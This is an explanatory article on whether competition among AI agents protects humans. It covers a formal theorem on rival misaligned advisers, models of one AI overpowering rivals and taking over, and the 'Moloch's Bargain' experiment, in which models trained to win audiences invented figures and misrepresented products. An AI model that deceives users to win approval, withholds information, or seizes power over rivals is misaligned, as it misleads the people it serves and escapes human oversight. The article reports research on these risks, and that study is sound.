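# Whether competition among many AI agents secures outcomes good for humans

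## What the claim says, and the positions humans can occupy

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps, for itself or for whoever deploys it. A simple example is a program that looks for a washing machine, compares the offers and buys one. Many researchers and companies expect large numbers of such agents, some far more capable than people, to trade, bargain and compete with each other. Some expect this competition to protect humans, much as having several shops in a town protects shoppers. Others expect rival agents to do humans as much harm as a single powerful AI could. The dispute is about whether competition protects the weaker party, the side with less capability or power in an interaction. With advanced AI, that will usually be humans, or people whose agents are less capable than other people's.

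Competition appeals to people largely because alignment is hard. An AI is aligned when it pursues what the people it serves want. An aligned AI travel agent books the flight its user would have picked after seeing all the fares, while a misaligned one favours, slightly or heavily, the airline that pays commission. Developers have no method that guarantees alignment, but they might not need one if competition made misaligned AIs behave well anyway.

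Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) give this hope its strongest formal version in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They model a user who consults several AIs, each with interests different from hers, and then decides what to do. They prove that under certain conditions she ends up about as well off as if she had consulted one perfectly aligned AI. The central condition is that her interests lie close to some weighted average of the AIs' interests, which can be true even when every AI is badly misaligned. The result holds in every equilibrium of their model, meaning every set of strategies in which no participant would gain by changing only its own. For example, when everyone in a country drives on the left, no single driver does better by moving to the right.

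Sam Altman made a looser and much broader claim in 2015, when he and Elon Musk were launching OpenAI and planned to give its work away. An interviewer asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that "many, many AIs" would probably do the same. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes his answer.

These promises differ in why the human does well. The user in the theorem does well because AIs that want to influence her decision must outdo each other, while Altman's ordinary human does well even if he has nothing any AI wants, because some AIs obstruct others.

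### Customer, owner, rival and bystander

Two bakeries on the same street each spend $2 to make a loaf. If one charges $4, the other can charge $3.80 and take most of the trade, and the undercutting can continue until the price is not far above $2. Neither baker needs any goodwill for this to happen. The price falls because the customer has an outside option, which is what a party gets if it walks away from a deal (here, the loaf next door). This option protects the customer only if they can tell good bread from bad and the bakers have not agreed on a price. Still, a customer whose choice the rivals are seeking is in about the best position competition offers.

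A person who owns a competing agent is in a less comfortable position than a customer. For example, two neighbours dispute the position of a fence and each hires a lawyer. While they were choosing, they were customers, and the lawyers had reason to please them. Now the lawyers are fighting each other, and the neighbour with the better lawyer tends to get the fence where she wants it. If both pay for better lawyers, the fence may end up where it would have been anyway, with larger bills on both sides. An owner needs her agent to be good relative to the other side's and to serve her faithfully, and competition alone ensures neither.

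Humans can also be among the competitors. When two carpenters bid for the same kitchen, the householder gains at the carpenters' expense. If a robot replaces one of them and can do the job for $500, the human carpenter cannot charge much more than that for the same work, however high his rent is. Competition among several robot firms would make things worse for him by pushing the price down towards what the robots cost to run. More AI bidders would also hurt humans who need the same land or electricity, by pushing its price up.

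The last case is two paint factories on a river. A filter would add $1 to the cost of a tin, and each factory makes 50 cents of profit per tin. If only one factory fits the filter, it must either sell at a loss or raise its price and lose buyers to the other. So both leave it off, paint stays cheap, and the villagers downstream drink polluted water. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. The villagers buy no paint, so they can't put pressure on a factory by switching to its competitor, and a third factory would only add to the pollution. Competition might help them if the cheapest way of making paint happened to be the cleanest. Otherwise they need a court or a rule that binds every factory.

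| Position | Everyday case | What the person can use | Effect of more rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Two bakeries | Custom that rivals want | Usually helps |
| Owner of an agent | Two lawyers | The relative quality of her agent | More choice when hiring, no promise of winning |
| Rival for work or resources | Two carpenters | A lower price or better work | Usually hurts |
| Bystander | Two paint factories | Nothing the rivals compete for | Need not help, can hurt |

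One person can be in all four positions at once. A shop assistant who asks an AI to buy her a television is a customer of the company that runs it, and she is the owner of an agent when it deals with the store's system. Her employer may be considering a similar system to do her job. If data centres raise the price of electricity on her street, she pays the higher price too. A proof that she does well as a customer does not show that she does well in the other three positions. In the model of Collina and colleagues, the AIs can affect the world only through what they tell the user, and she alone acts. This assumption fits an AI adviser, but not an AI that can take the job, the land or the clean water without asking her.

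### Who competes with whom

"Competition between AIs" can mean competition between the companies that build them, as when OpenAI and Google compete for the same subscribers. It can mean competition between agents that act for different owners, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggling over a car. Or it can mean competition between AI systems that have goals of their own and want resources or influence to pursue them.

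Collina and colleagues mostly write about companies, but they remark that the strategic players could also be AIs that train other AIs. The mathematics would be the same, but the practical results might differ considerably, because a company that loses users loses revenue, and a court can fine it. Whether an AI with its own goals has anything comparable to lose depends on what those goals are and on who can switch it off.

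Rivalry between companies can also limit price competition among stores. In autumn 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, from shopping on its site. According to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*, Amazon said the agent violated its conditions of use, though it is reportedly considering a reversal. United Airlines prohibits outside agents from booking flights, while Walmart plans to admit Muse on terms Walmart set. Whatever Amazon's motive, shoppers who wanted Muse to compare prices across all the big stores lost part of that comparison because of Amazon's dispute with Meta.

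### Safer than one AI, or good for humans

A world is unipolar when a single AI system or its owner dominates, and multipolar when several hold comparable power. Among states, the Mediterranean under Rome was unipolar, and Europe in 1900, with its handful of great powers, was multipolar.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to compare a world where one AI wins with a world where many survive. Suppose each new superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the winner is aligned. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will almost certainly be aligned. The chance that none is aligned is about 12% with 20 AIs (0.9^20) and roughly one in 38,000 with 100. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans would probably do better in the world with many AIs, where they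 would have advocates and might have some influence in coalitions, as small states sometimes do.

The arithmetic holds only if the AIs succeed or fail independently. If every developer uses similar data and training methods, the failures may well occur together, and a hundred AIs would then give little more security than one. A tenth of the population must also be enough to protect anybody. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many AIs only tentatively. They warn that AIs in lasting conflict could leave humanity as a "civilian casualty", and that if such conflict were likely enough, gambling on one AI might be safer.

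They also ask whether many AIs would be around for long. In their simplest model the first AI attacks its rivals as soon as it can, and the second needs time to prepare a defence. The result is unipolar when

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second AI's development trails the first's. The time either AI takes to become powerful drops out, because the model assumes that it is the same for both. With an average lag of 15 units of time, an attack that takes 30 and a defence that takes 3, and some spread around each figure, the chance of a unipolar outcome is about 0.3%. With a lag of 60, an attack of 6 and a defence of 3, it is close to certain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a provisional case that attacks will be quick compared with both defence and lag, so the outcome they prefer may not be the one to expect by default.

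The AI researcher Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, leans weakly the other way. An AI that improves itself pulls away from its rivals only if it can double its capability in much less time than its lead over them. If training a successor takes three to six months, a leader a few months ahead has time for few rounds of improvement.

All of this compares many AIs with one AI. A person deciding whether to welcome a world of many AIs also wants to know how well humans would live in it, since it could be better than a world with one dominant AI and still be bad. Suppose one dominant AI would treat humans well with a probability of 10%, and a world of many AIs would do so with a probability of 30% (the second figure is invented for illustration). The world of many AIs would be three times as likely to go well, but it would still have a 70% chance of going badly.

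Checks among AIs can also fail to protect humans for a structural reason. The blog Bayesian Investor describes the worry that AIs might keep each other in check yet act towards humans as an unchecked government that has little need of them. Human history has a precedent in the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where European powers wary of each other negotiated rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African ruler took part. The powers did restrain each other, but this did little to help the people who lived on the land.

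Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, concludes that competition among several powerful AIs is better for humanity than rule by one. The computer scientist Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, worries more about the humans in charge, and argues that an institution controlling access to the most advanced AI can come to see itself as the technology's governor. The economist Robin Hanson expects the law that AIs need among themselves to protect human property too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, argues that having several equally powerful AIs would not save anyone, since they could cooperate with each other and leave humans out. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, fears that natural selection among AIs will favour the selfish ones.

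Beren finds merit in both sides. With many AIs, developers can learn from mistakes with the first and do better with the next, whereas a single dominant AI allows only one attempt. But AIs that don't spend resources on helping humans may gradually outcompete those that do.

### How much agents trade in late 2026

So far agents do very little of the world's buying. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that agents placed about $20 million of orders through Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe, over the weekend from Black Friday to Cyber Monday in November 2026. Stripe processed $40 billion of payments of all kinds over the same weekend a year earlier. Link carries only some of the agent purchases that pass through Stripe, so agents' true share is somewhat higher than the ratio of those two figures. The consultancy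 Bain estimates that agents make 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and account for 0.2% of their value, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026).

Agents' spending through Link was 95% higher on Black Friday than on the Friday before, but total US online retail spending more than tripled between the same two days, according to Adobe data in CoinTurk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. CoinTurk, a Turkish cryptocurrency site, also relays a count of 68.3 million blockchain payments by agents in the third quarter, worth $3.7 million in total. At about five cents each, these look more like programs paying for small online services than households shopping.

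AI agents are also not yet very good at shopping. Visa sent 22 of them on 15 shopping trips each to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase or a suggestion that suited the shopper. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) adds that 54% of American adults have used AI for some shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle the payment. Retailers are cautious too. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, and Target's new terms treat an agent's purchases as the shopper's own decisions, so the shopper pays for the agent's mistakes.

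Most of these purchases go through an ordinary checkout at the listed price. Buyers' and sellers' agents still bargain with each other mostly in experiments, though some sellers are preparing for machine buyers. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a Gartner survey in which 39% of senior marketing leaders had already tailored product information, prices or offers to such buyers. Agents working in groups are more common in software development, where programmers run several on one project and let them pass tasks to each other.

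AI's influence on what humans themselves buy is far larger. Salesforce, which sells AI tools to retailers, predicted that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion, or about a fifth, of the $357 billion that shoppers worldwide would spend online in the week around Black Friday. Unlike Bain's figure, this one includes purchases that an AI recommends but a human makes, so for now AIs affect purchases mostly by giving advice.

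## Competition to advise a person: when misaligned AIs cancel out

In Collina and colleagues' model (revised February 2026), a user's best action depends on facts she doesn't know, called the state of the world. The AIs that advise her know more about the state than she does. She and the AIs each have a utility function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every combination of her action and the state. Each AI tries to get her to take actions that score well on its own function.

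The AI providers move first. Each commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its AI replies to any message at any point in a conversation. A company does roughly this when it finishes training a model and releases it. The user then learns the rules, for instance by using the products, and decides how to question the AIs. She can ask them all the same thing, or show one AI's answer to the others and ask for criticism. Finally, she talks to them, updates her beliefs and acts. The perfectly aligned AI used for comparison has the same utility function as the user.

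### The market alignment condition

Write u(a, y) for the user's utility when she takes action a in state y, and U₁ to Uₖ for the utilities of the k AIs. The market alignment condition holds with error ε if there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

−ε ≤ w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) ≤ ε

for every action a and every state y. In words, if somebody mixed the AIs' utilities in the right proportions and shifted the result up or down by a fixed amount, it would never be more than ε away from the user's own utility. She doesn't need to know the weights, because they appear only in the proof.

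Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug makers. Some invented figures make the example easier to follow. Every patient needs drug A, drug B or no drug. The doctor's utility is 0.6 when she makes the right choice and 0.3 when she makes a wrong one. Maker A's AI values the patient's health as much as she does, but its utility is 0.3 higher whenever she prescribes drug A and 0.3 lower whenever she prescribes drug B. Maker B's AI has the opposite bias. For a patient who needs drug A, the utilities are:

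| Doctor's choice | Doctor | Maker A's AI | Maker B's AI | Average of the two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Drug B | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| No drug | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Maker B's AI prefers the wrong drug for this patient, and maker A's AI prefers the wrong drug for patients who need drug B. The average of the two AIs' utilities still equals the doctor's utility in every row, because one maker gains from each prescription what the other loses. The condition therefore holds with weights of one half and ε = 0.

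### Why somebody gains by turning honest

Suppose both AIs are so evasive that the doctor makes the right choice for only two patients in three, which gives her an average utility of 0.5. If either AI told her everything it knows, she would choose correctly every time and get 0.6. The average of the makers' utilities always equals hers, so it would also rise from 0.5 to 0.6. One maker may lose from this, but then the other gains more than 0.2. Either maker can make the change alone, so the one that gains will do it. The evasive arrangement is therefore not an equilibrium, and neither is any other in which the doctor gets less than 0.6.

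The general proof has the same steps. Take any equilibrium and call its outcome E. Any provider could switch to the conversation rule that a perfectly aligned AI would use. Call the outcome after such a switch H. Because E is an equilibrium, no provider gains from switching:

Uᵢ(H) ≤ Uᵢ(E) for every provider i

Multiplying each inequality by that provider's weight and adding them all up gives

w₁U₁(H) + … + wₖUₖ(H) ≤ w₁U₁(E) + … + wₖUₖ(E)

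By the market alignment condition, both sides are within ε of the user's own utility less the constant c. The left side is therefore at least u(H) − c − ε, and the right side is at most u(E) − c + ε. The constant drops out, which leaves

u(E) ≥ u(H) − 2ε

The user's utility at H is at least what a perfectly aligned AI would give her, since she can ignore everyone except the honest provider. In equilibrium she therefore loses at most 2ε. The error counts twice because the mixture of utilities may be too low by ε at one outcome and too high by ε at the other.

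The inequalities can be added this way only if they all refer to the same H, so Collina and colleagues also require that the outcome be the same whichever provider turns honest. Suppose the doctor would write one set of prescriptions if maker A were honest and a different set if maker B were. Then neither maker might have a reason to be honest, even if the doctor would gain from either one's honesty. The condition holds whenever one honest AI can tell the user enough to find her best action, because she then takes that action no matter who informed her. It can fail when messages are too short to carry the relevant facts.

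It can also fail when the AIs know different things. Collina and colleagues assume that they all observe the same facts. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) covers a case where each adviser privately sees only one component of the state, so no single adviser could tell the user everything.

Now suppose that both makers also gain 0.1 whenever the doctor prescribes anything, perhaps because patients who take one drug often take others later. The makers' average utility is then 0.1 above the doctor's when she prescribes and equal to hers when she doesn't. Adding a constant of −0.05 to the average brings it within 0.05 of her utility in both cases, so ε is at most 0.05, and the loss the theorem permits rises from 0 to 0.10.

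With the figures above, the doctor would still lose nothing, because a needless prescription does the patient 0.3 of harm, and a shared gain of 0.1 is too small to outweigh that in the makers' average. The danger arises when the harm is smaller than the shared gain. If a drug does only 0.05 of harm to some patients, the makers on average prefer that she prescribe it, and perhaps neither has a reason to tell her not to.

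The providers must also take account of each other. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge's utility is 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The lawyers' utilities add up to hers. Suppose each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict without further information. The defence lawyer presents all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent, which makes innocence just likely enough for the judge to acquit. Her expected utility is then 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone without hearing either lawyer. A prosecutor who took the defence lawyer's strategy into account would see that telling the truth raises his own expected utility from 2/3 to 4/3. If he told the truth,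 the judge would get the full 2.

### A user who makes mistakes, and a user who picks one AI

So far an honest AI has had to lead the user to exactly her best action. Collina and colleagues also prove a guarantee for cases where it can only give her good estimates of how well each action would turn out. With estimates, a tiny difference between what two honest AIs convey could tip her from one action to another, so the outcome would depend on which AI had turned honest. Making her choices change gradually with the estimates solves this problem. She reports her true beliefs at every step of the conversation and then picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(λ × estimated utility). If λ is 10 and two actions have estimated utilities of 0.6 and 0.3, she takes the better one about 95% of the time. Economists call this quantal response and use it to model people who usually choose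 well but sometimes make mistakes.

The loss this theorem permits has three parts: 2ε for misalignment, an amount for errors in her estimates, and at most log(number of actions)/λ for her slips. A higher λ reduces the slips but makes her choices more sensitive to errors in the estimates. The proof also assumes that her knowledge and the AIs' knowledge are substitutes, such as readings from two thermometers in the same room. Under this assumption, she and an honest AI reach accurate estimates if they keep exchanging beliefs until they agree. The proof does not cover knowledge that is useful only in combination, such as the two halves of a password.

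With three actions, a tolerated estimation error of 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure, the formulas in the proof require about 10^21 rounds of conversation. Real conversations could well converge much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Another theorem drops these assumptions and changes the game. After the providers have committed, the user evaluates each AI, signs up with the one that serves her best and ignores the rest. An employer that tests several chatbots and buys one does much the same. Since only one AI influences her, an honest AI produces the same outcome whoever provides it, and the market alignment condition is enough to limit her loss to 2ε. However, she is only guaranteed about what one aligned AI could have given her, which may be a lower benchmark because that AI might not have been able to tell her everything she needed.

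Each provider in this game cares what the user does, even if she doesn't pick its AI. Maker B loses a sale when the doctor prescribes drug A, even if she never subscribed to maker B's service. The game differs in this way from AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. In AI debate, two AIs argue before a human judge, and each aims only to be declared the winner.

### What economists know about rival persuaders

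Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced Bayesian persuasion in 2011 with a model of one informed sender and one receiver. The sender commits in advance to what he will reveal in each state of the world, and the receiver knows this policy and acts on what she hears. Collina and colleagues extend this theory to long conversations in which both sides have information to share.

A single biased adviser can be of little help to the user. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models a user who answers n yes-or-no questions and gets a point for each correct answer. An AI adviser knows all the answers, but its goal is to get her to say yes as often as possible. Her expected score without the AI is R. If the AI uses a strategy that is optimal for its own goal, her score is at most (n + R)/2, so its advice closes no more than half of the gap between R and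 a perfect score.

A user who would get 6 out of 10 right on her own therefore gets at most 8. If the answers are statistically independent, she stays at 6. Since she can always score at least n/2 by herself, the AI never raises her score by more than 50%. Yachbes and Tardos also constructed a six-question case in which her score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, an increase of about 26%. These figures are the most she can gain from an AI without competitors. But she never scores below R, because in this kind of model she understands the AI's strategy and can ignore its advice.

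Adding senders does not always reveal more information. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that the effect is ambiguous in general and depends on which signals each sender can send. In their slides on the subject, they contrast this with a long tradition in law and politics which holds that competition does reveal more, citing free speech law, media ownership rules and adversarial trials as examples. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, found that more competition does tend to reveal more information when every sender can choose any signal, including one correlated with the signals of others.

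The number of rivals needed varies greatly between models. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), by Pak Hung Au and Keiichi Kawai, covers senders who each want the receiver to choose their proposal and who decide how much to reveal about its quality. Each sender reveals more as the number of senders grows, but they all reveal everything only as that number approaches infinity. The doctor above needs only two rivals, because the makers' biases happen to offset each other exactly.

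Ronen Gradwohl and colleagues (2022) also found that a receiver who picks one of several senders can push them into full disclosure, even if the senders' biases don't cancel out. They assumed that senders are unsure of each other's aims and that each has some chance of being perfectly aligned with the receiver. The possibility of one truthful rival then puts pressure on all the others to disclose.

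In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) compared laboratory games with one sender to games in which a second sender spoke publicly after the first. Receivers learned significantly more with two senders, but still much less than the senders could have told them. Most of the increase came from what the second sender added, and little came from the first being more open.

### Tests with language models

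Collina and colleagues tested whether the biases of language models cancel out. They took 1,000 short moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini rate the action in each from 0 to 100 in the role of an everyday person who relies on gut feeling. These ratings stood in for the user's utility. GPT-4.1 then rephrased the instruction in 100 ways, and each version produced an "AI" with somewhat different moral judgements. The best weighted combination of all 100 had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single AI.

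Collina and colleagues also tested the idea on real people's opinions, using average film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. They gave each of 100 AIs a different version of an instruction to rate films as an average viewer would. The best combination cut the error by about 75%, or by 71% when the weights had to add up to 1. They fitted the weights on one part of the data and measured the errors on another, so the improvement does not come merely from having 100 numbers to adjust. The best combinations used only about 18 of the AIs for the moral scenarios and 26 for the films. Results were similar when the AIs started from six distinct characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher and a legal analyst for the scenarios, or an action fan and a comedy fan for the films.

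On the film ratings, however, the plain average of the AIs' ratings did worse than the best single AI. Averaging would remove most of the error if each AI's ratings were the true ones plus independent random errors, so many of the AIs were probably wrong in the same direction. A tendency to rate every film too high would not weaken the theorem, because the constant c absorbs it. Other shared errors would count towards ε.

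Collina and colleagues compared language models with individual people using the OpinionQA dataset, which contains people's answers to Pew Research Center opinion surveys and the answers of nine language models. They drew 50 respondents at random from each of several surveys. The best combination of models matched these respondents more closely than the best single model did, and the match generally improved as the researchers added models.

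All these tests measure average error, but ε in the theorem is the largest error for any action in any state. A mixture of AIs can agree with a person on nearly everything and still be far off on one question that matters. The moral scenarios are also an easy case, because the "user" is a language model and most of the AIs are the same model with a reworded instruction.

Collina and colleagues also simulated the game in which the user picks one AI. They made three tables of utilities for a user and five or six AIs. Two tables used invented numbers, and the third was based on MovieLens, with each AI representing the fans of one film genre. Each AI started with the advice policy that suited it best, and the user picked the AI that served her best. The AIs she didn't pick then took turns offering policies that were better for both her and themselves, until none of them could find one.

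The user's utility never fell below the theoretical lower bound. In a few cases her worst equilibrium exactly matched the bound, but mostly she did better, and her utility was higher when ε was lower. In most cases, adding a second AI raised her utility considerably. A program calculated every move from the tables, so the simulation supports the mathematics but does not show whether real companies would reach an equilibrium.

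### Many users with different interests

A real provider serves many people who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to this case and finds that the outcome depends largely on whether providers can treat each user separately. A provider can do this with a chatbot that remembers its users, but not with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run and which follows the same rule for everybody.

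They prove by example that users can all end up learning nothing when each provider must follow a single rule for everybody. The example works roughly like this. Two users, Anna and Ben, each look for a prize hidden in one of 20 boxes. Finding it is worth 0.9 to a user, and walking away is worth 0.05, slightly more than a blind guess. Two providers know where the prize is. Provider 1 gets 1/4 if Anna finds it and 3/4 if Ben walks away. Provider 2 gets 1/4 if Ben finds it and 3/4 if Anna walks away. If each provider must tell both users the same thing, it gets 3/4 by staying silent and only 1/4 by telling the truth. Both providers can therefore stay silent in equilibrium, and Anna and Ben walk away with 0.05 each.

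If the providers can answer each user privately, provider 1 tells Anna and provider 2 tells Ben, so both users find the prize. Each provider ends up with 1/4, although both would have preferred that neither of them answer. Collina and colleagues compare this to a 1988 paper by Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives, in which competing firms that can set a separate price for each customer drive each other's prices down to cost.

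The general result for personalised AIs requires that each provider's utility split into separate parts for separate users, and that each user's utility be close to a mixture of the parts that concern her. Every user then gets nearly what an aligned AI could have given her using only the information that the providers have in common. Only some of the providers need to meet the condition. New users with unusual preferences do not weaken the guarantee for existing users.

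When everyone gets the same AI, the guarantee needs the stricter condition that each provider's own utility is close to a mixture of the users' utilities. Such a provider wants its users to do well, though it may care far more about some than others. This protection is fragile. In one example, a newcomer whom the provider would like to keep ignorant joins the market, so the provider stops informing anybody, and an existing user's utility drops from 1 to 2/3.

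Collina and colleagues checked both conditions on OpinionQA, treating demographic groups as users. The error was 30–40% larger for the stricter condition. The models' combined answers also fitted some groups less well than others, and among political groups they fitted the very conservative worst.

The guarantee for a common AI is also weaker for users whom no provider cares much about, because it multiplies the error for them. With one model on the market, the multiplier for the worst-served political group ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000, depending on the model. Even with a multiplier of 7, an ε of 0.05 would permit a loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one or two more models reduced the multiplier sharply, since different models tended to cover different groups.

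### Where the assumptions strain

Biases cancel only if they point in different directions, but AI companies share some interests. For example, every company might gain if people relied on AI more than is good for them. Weighting the providers differently can't remove a bias they all share, and neither can adding another provider with the same bias.

Opposite biases are not enough either, because they must leave the user's own interest when they cancel. Suppose the two drug makers cared only about sales and not about patients. No mixture of their utilities would then depend on whether a patient needed the drug. The error ε could not be below 0.15, and the permitted loss would be at least 0.30, the entire difference between a right and a wrong choice. Dilip Ravindran and Zhihan Cui proved in 2020 that directly opposed senders reveal everything under certain conditions, but Collina and colleagues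 point out that the receiver must then have a different best action in every state. This is impossible when there are more states than actions, as for a doctor with three options and thousands of kinds of patient.

Collina and colleagues also suggest that the condition could arise by accident. If developers all try to align their AIs with the user but err in random directions, the average of many AIs will be closely aligned with her. For the doctor, who has three actions and three types of patient, their formula requires nearly 1,200 AIs to bring ε down to 0.05 with 95% confidence. With 74 AIs, ε is 0.2, which permits a loss of 0.4 and so guarantees the doctor nothing. The formula is conservative, so fewer AIs may be enough. But Collina and colleagues name only six companies as examples of today's providers, and the formula assumes that the companies' errors are independent.

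The providers' commitment matters because turning honest attracts the user only if she can count on the AI to stay honest. Without commitment, a drug maker could release a frank AI, win the doctor over, and then change it to favour its own drug. Collina and colleagues think commitment describes current models fairly well, since training is expensive and the weights stay fixed after release. They expect it to fit less well as AI agents carry more memory between sessions and change over time. Memory also helps a provider personalise its AI, so the personalisation that protects a varied population of users in their later paper may undermine the commitment that both papers assume.

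Each provider must also be able to find its best reply to all the others. Safwan Hossain and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can be computationally intractable, as Yachbes and Tardos note. The providers must also decide independently, because if the drug makers agreed to punish the first of them to become honest, the gain from honesty could disappear.

The result also depends on how well the user can judge the AIs' advice. In the model, she knows every AI's conversation rule and draws the correct conclusion from every answer, which Collina and colleagues regard as unrealistic. A doctor can come closer to this by watching which patients recover. Someone who asks an AI whether to change careers sees only one result and never learns how the alternative would have gone. If users can't tell frank advice from flattery, a provider gains no advantage by offering frank advice, and it may lose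 easily misled users to providers whose AIs flatter them.

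## Competition for an audience that cannot check what it is told

Advertisers, politicians and AI advisers who depend on approval have a reason to say whatever wins it. If the audience recognises false claims, honesty is usually a good strategy. The theorem that limits a user's loss to 2ε assumes such an audience. Real audiences catch some lies and miss others, so whether a lie helps the speaker depends on how many people it attracts and how many it puts off.

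Suppose two shops each sell headphones to 50 of a town's 100 buyers. One shop considers claiming that its battery lasts 40 hours, when it really lasts 25. Twenty of the buyers know enough about batteries to catch the lie, and they would go to the other shop. The remaining 80 would believe it. The shop already sells to 40 of these 80, and the claim would raise that number by a fraction g. Lying pays if

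40 × (1 + g) > 50

which means that g must be more than 25%. In general, if a fraction p of buyers catches the lie, g must be more than p/(1 − p). That is about 5% when one buyer in 20 catches the lie, and 100% when half of them do.

If the claim raises sales among believers by 30%, the lying shop sells 52 pairs and the honest one 48. The honest shop can win back its two lost sales by making the same claim. The believers then divide evenly again, as do the buyers who have caught both shops lying but still need headphones. Each shop therefore sells more by lying, whatever the other does. When both lie, they sell 50 pairs each, as before, but 80 buyers now believe something false about batteries. A shop with no rival would sell to all 100 buyers anyway, so it would gain nothing by lying. A fine worth more than two sales would make honesty more profitable again, but only if someone could prove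 the lie.

### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. They used two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronic products, campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to these sources. For each task, they used 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

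The audience was 20 characters played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each character read two competing messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose one message to buy from, vote for or like. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, keeps the message that most characters preferred and trains the model to write more like it. The other, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the characters thought of the messages. The trained models then competed against their untrained versions, and a larger model, GPT-4o, looked for harmful content in what each had written. With text feedback, the results were:

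| Setting | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Misrepresentation (sales) or invented figures (others), before → after | Populist language (elections) or unsafe encouragement (social media), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | – |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | – |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
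| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

A win rate of 50% would mean training had made no difference. Harmful content became more common everywhere except in Llama's social media posts, which contained fewer invented figures after training. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, a trained model gave the death toll as 80, although the article gave it as at least 78.

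El and Zou summarise their results in more dramatic numbers: a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. For social media, they report 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The gains are percentage points above a 50% win rate, while the increases in harm are relative to rates that were mostly low. The 188.6% increase, for example, is a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49.

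Only the social media figures come from a single trained model. The sales figures combine Llama's gain under rejection fine-tuning with its increase in deception under text feedback, and the election figures combine Llama's votes with Qwen's disinformation and populism. The pattern is less regular within single runs. For example, rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's misrepresentation in sales by 57%, or about five more pitches in 1,024, but barely changed its win rate.

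The experiment also does not show how much of the change came from the audience's preferences. A model trained on randomly chosen messages might have changed too, and the comparison with untrained models can't separate the two effects. The results do show that dishonesty grew in most of the runs despite an instruction to stay truthful.

### What simulated audiences can show

The audience consisted of characters from a dataset of fictional people, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. The characters saw only the two messages, so they could not look up the product, read a review or return the product if its description was false. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the problem.

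A repeat of the experiment used a simulated audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won by similar or larger margins. Populist language still rose by 19% on average and misrepresentation in sales by 18%, but invented figures in campaign speeches did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The harm that training produces therefore depends on the audience, and neither simulated audience is much like the public.

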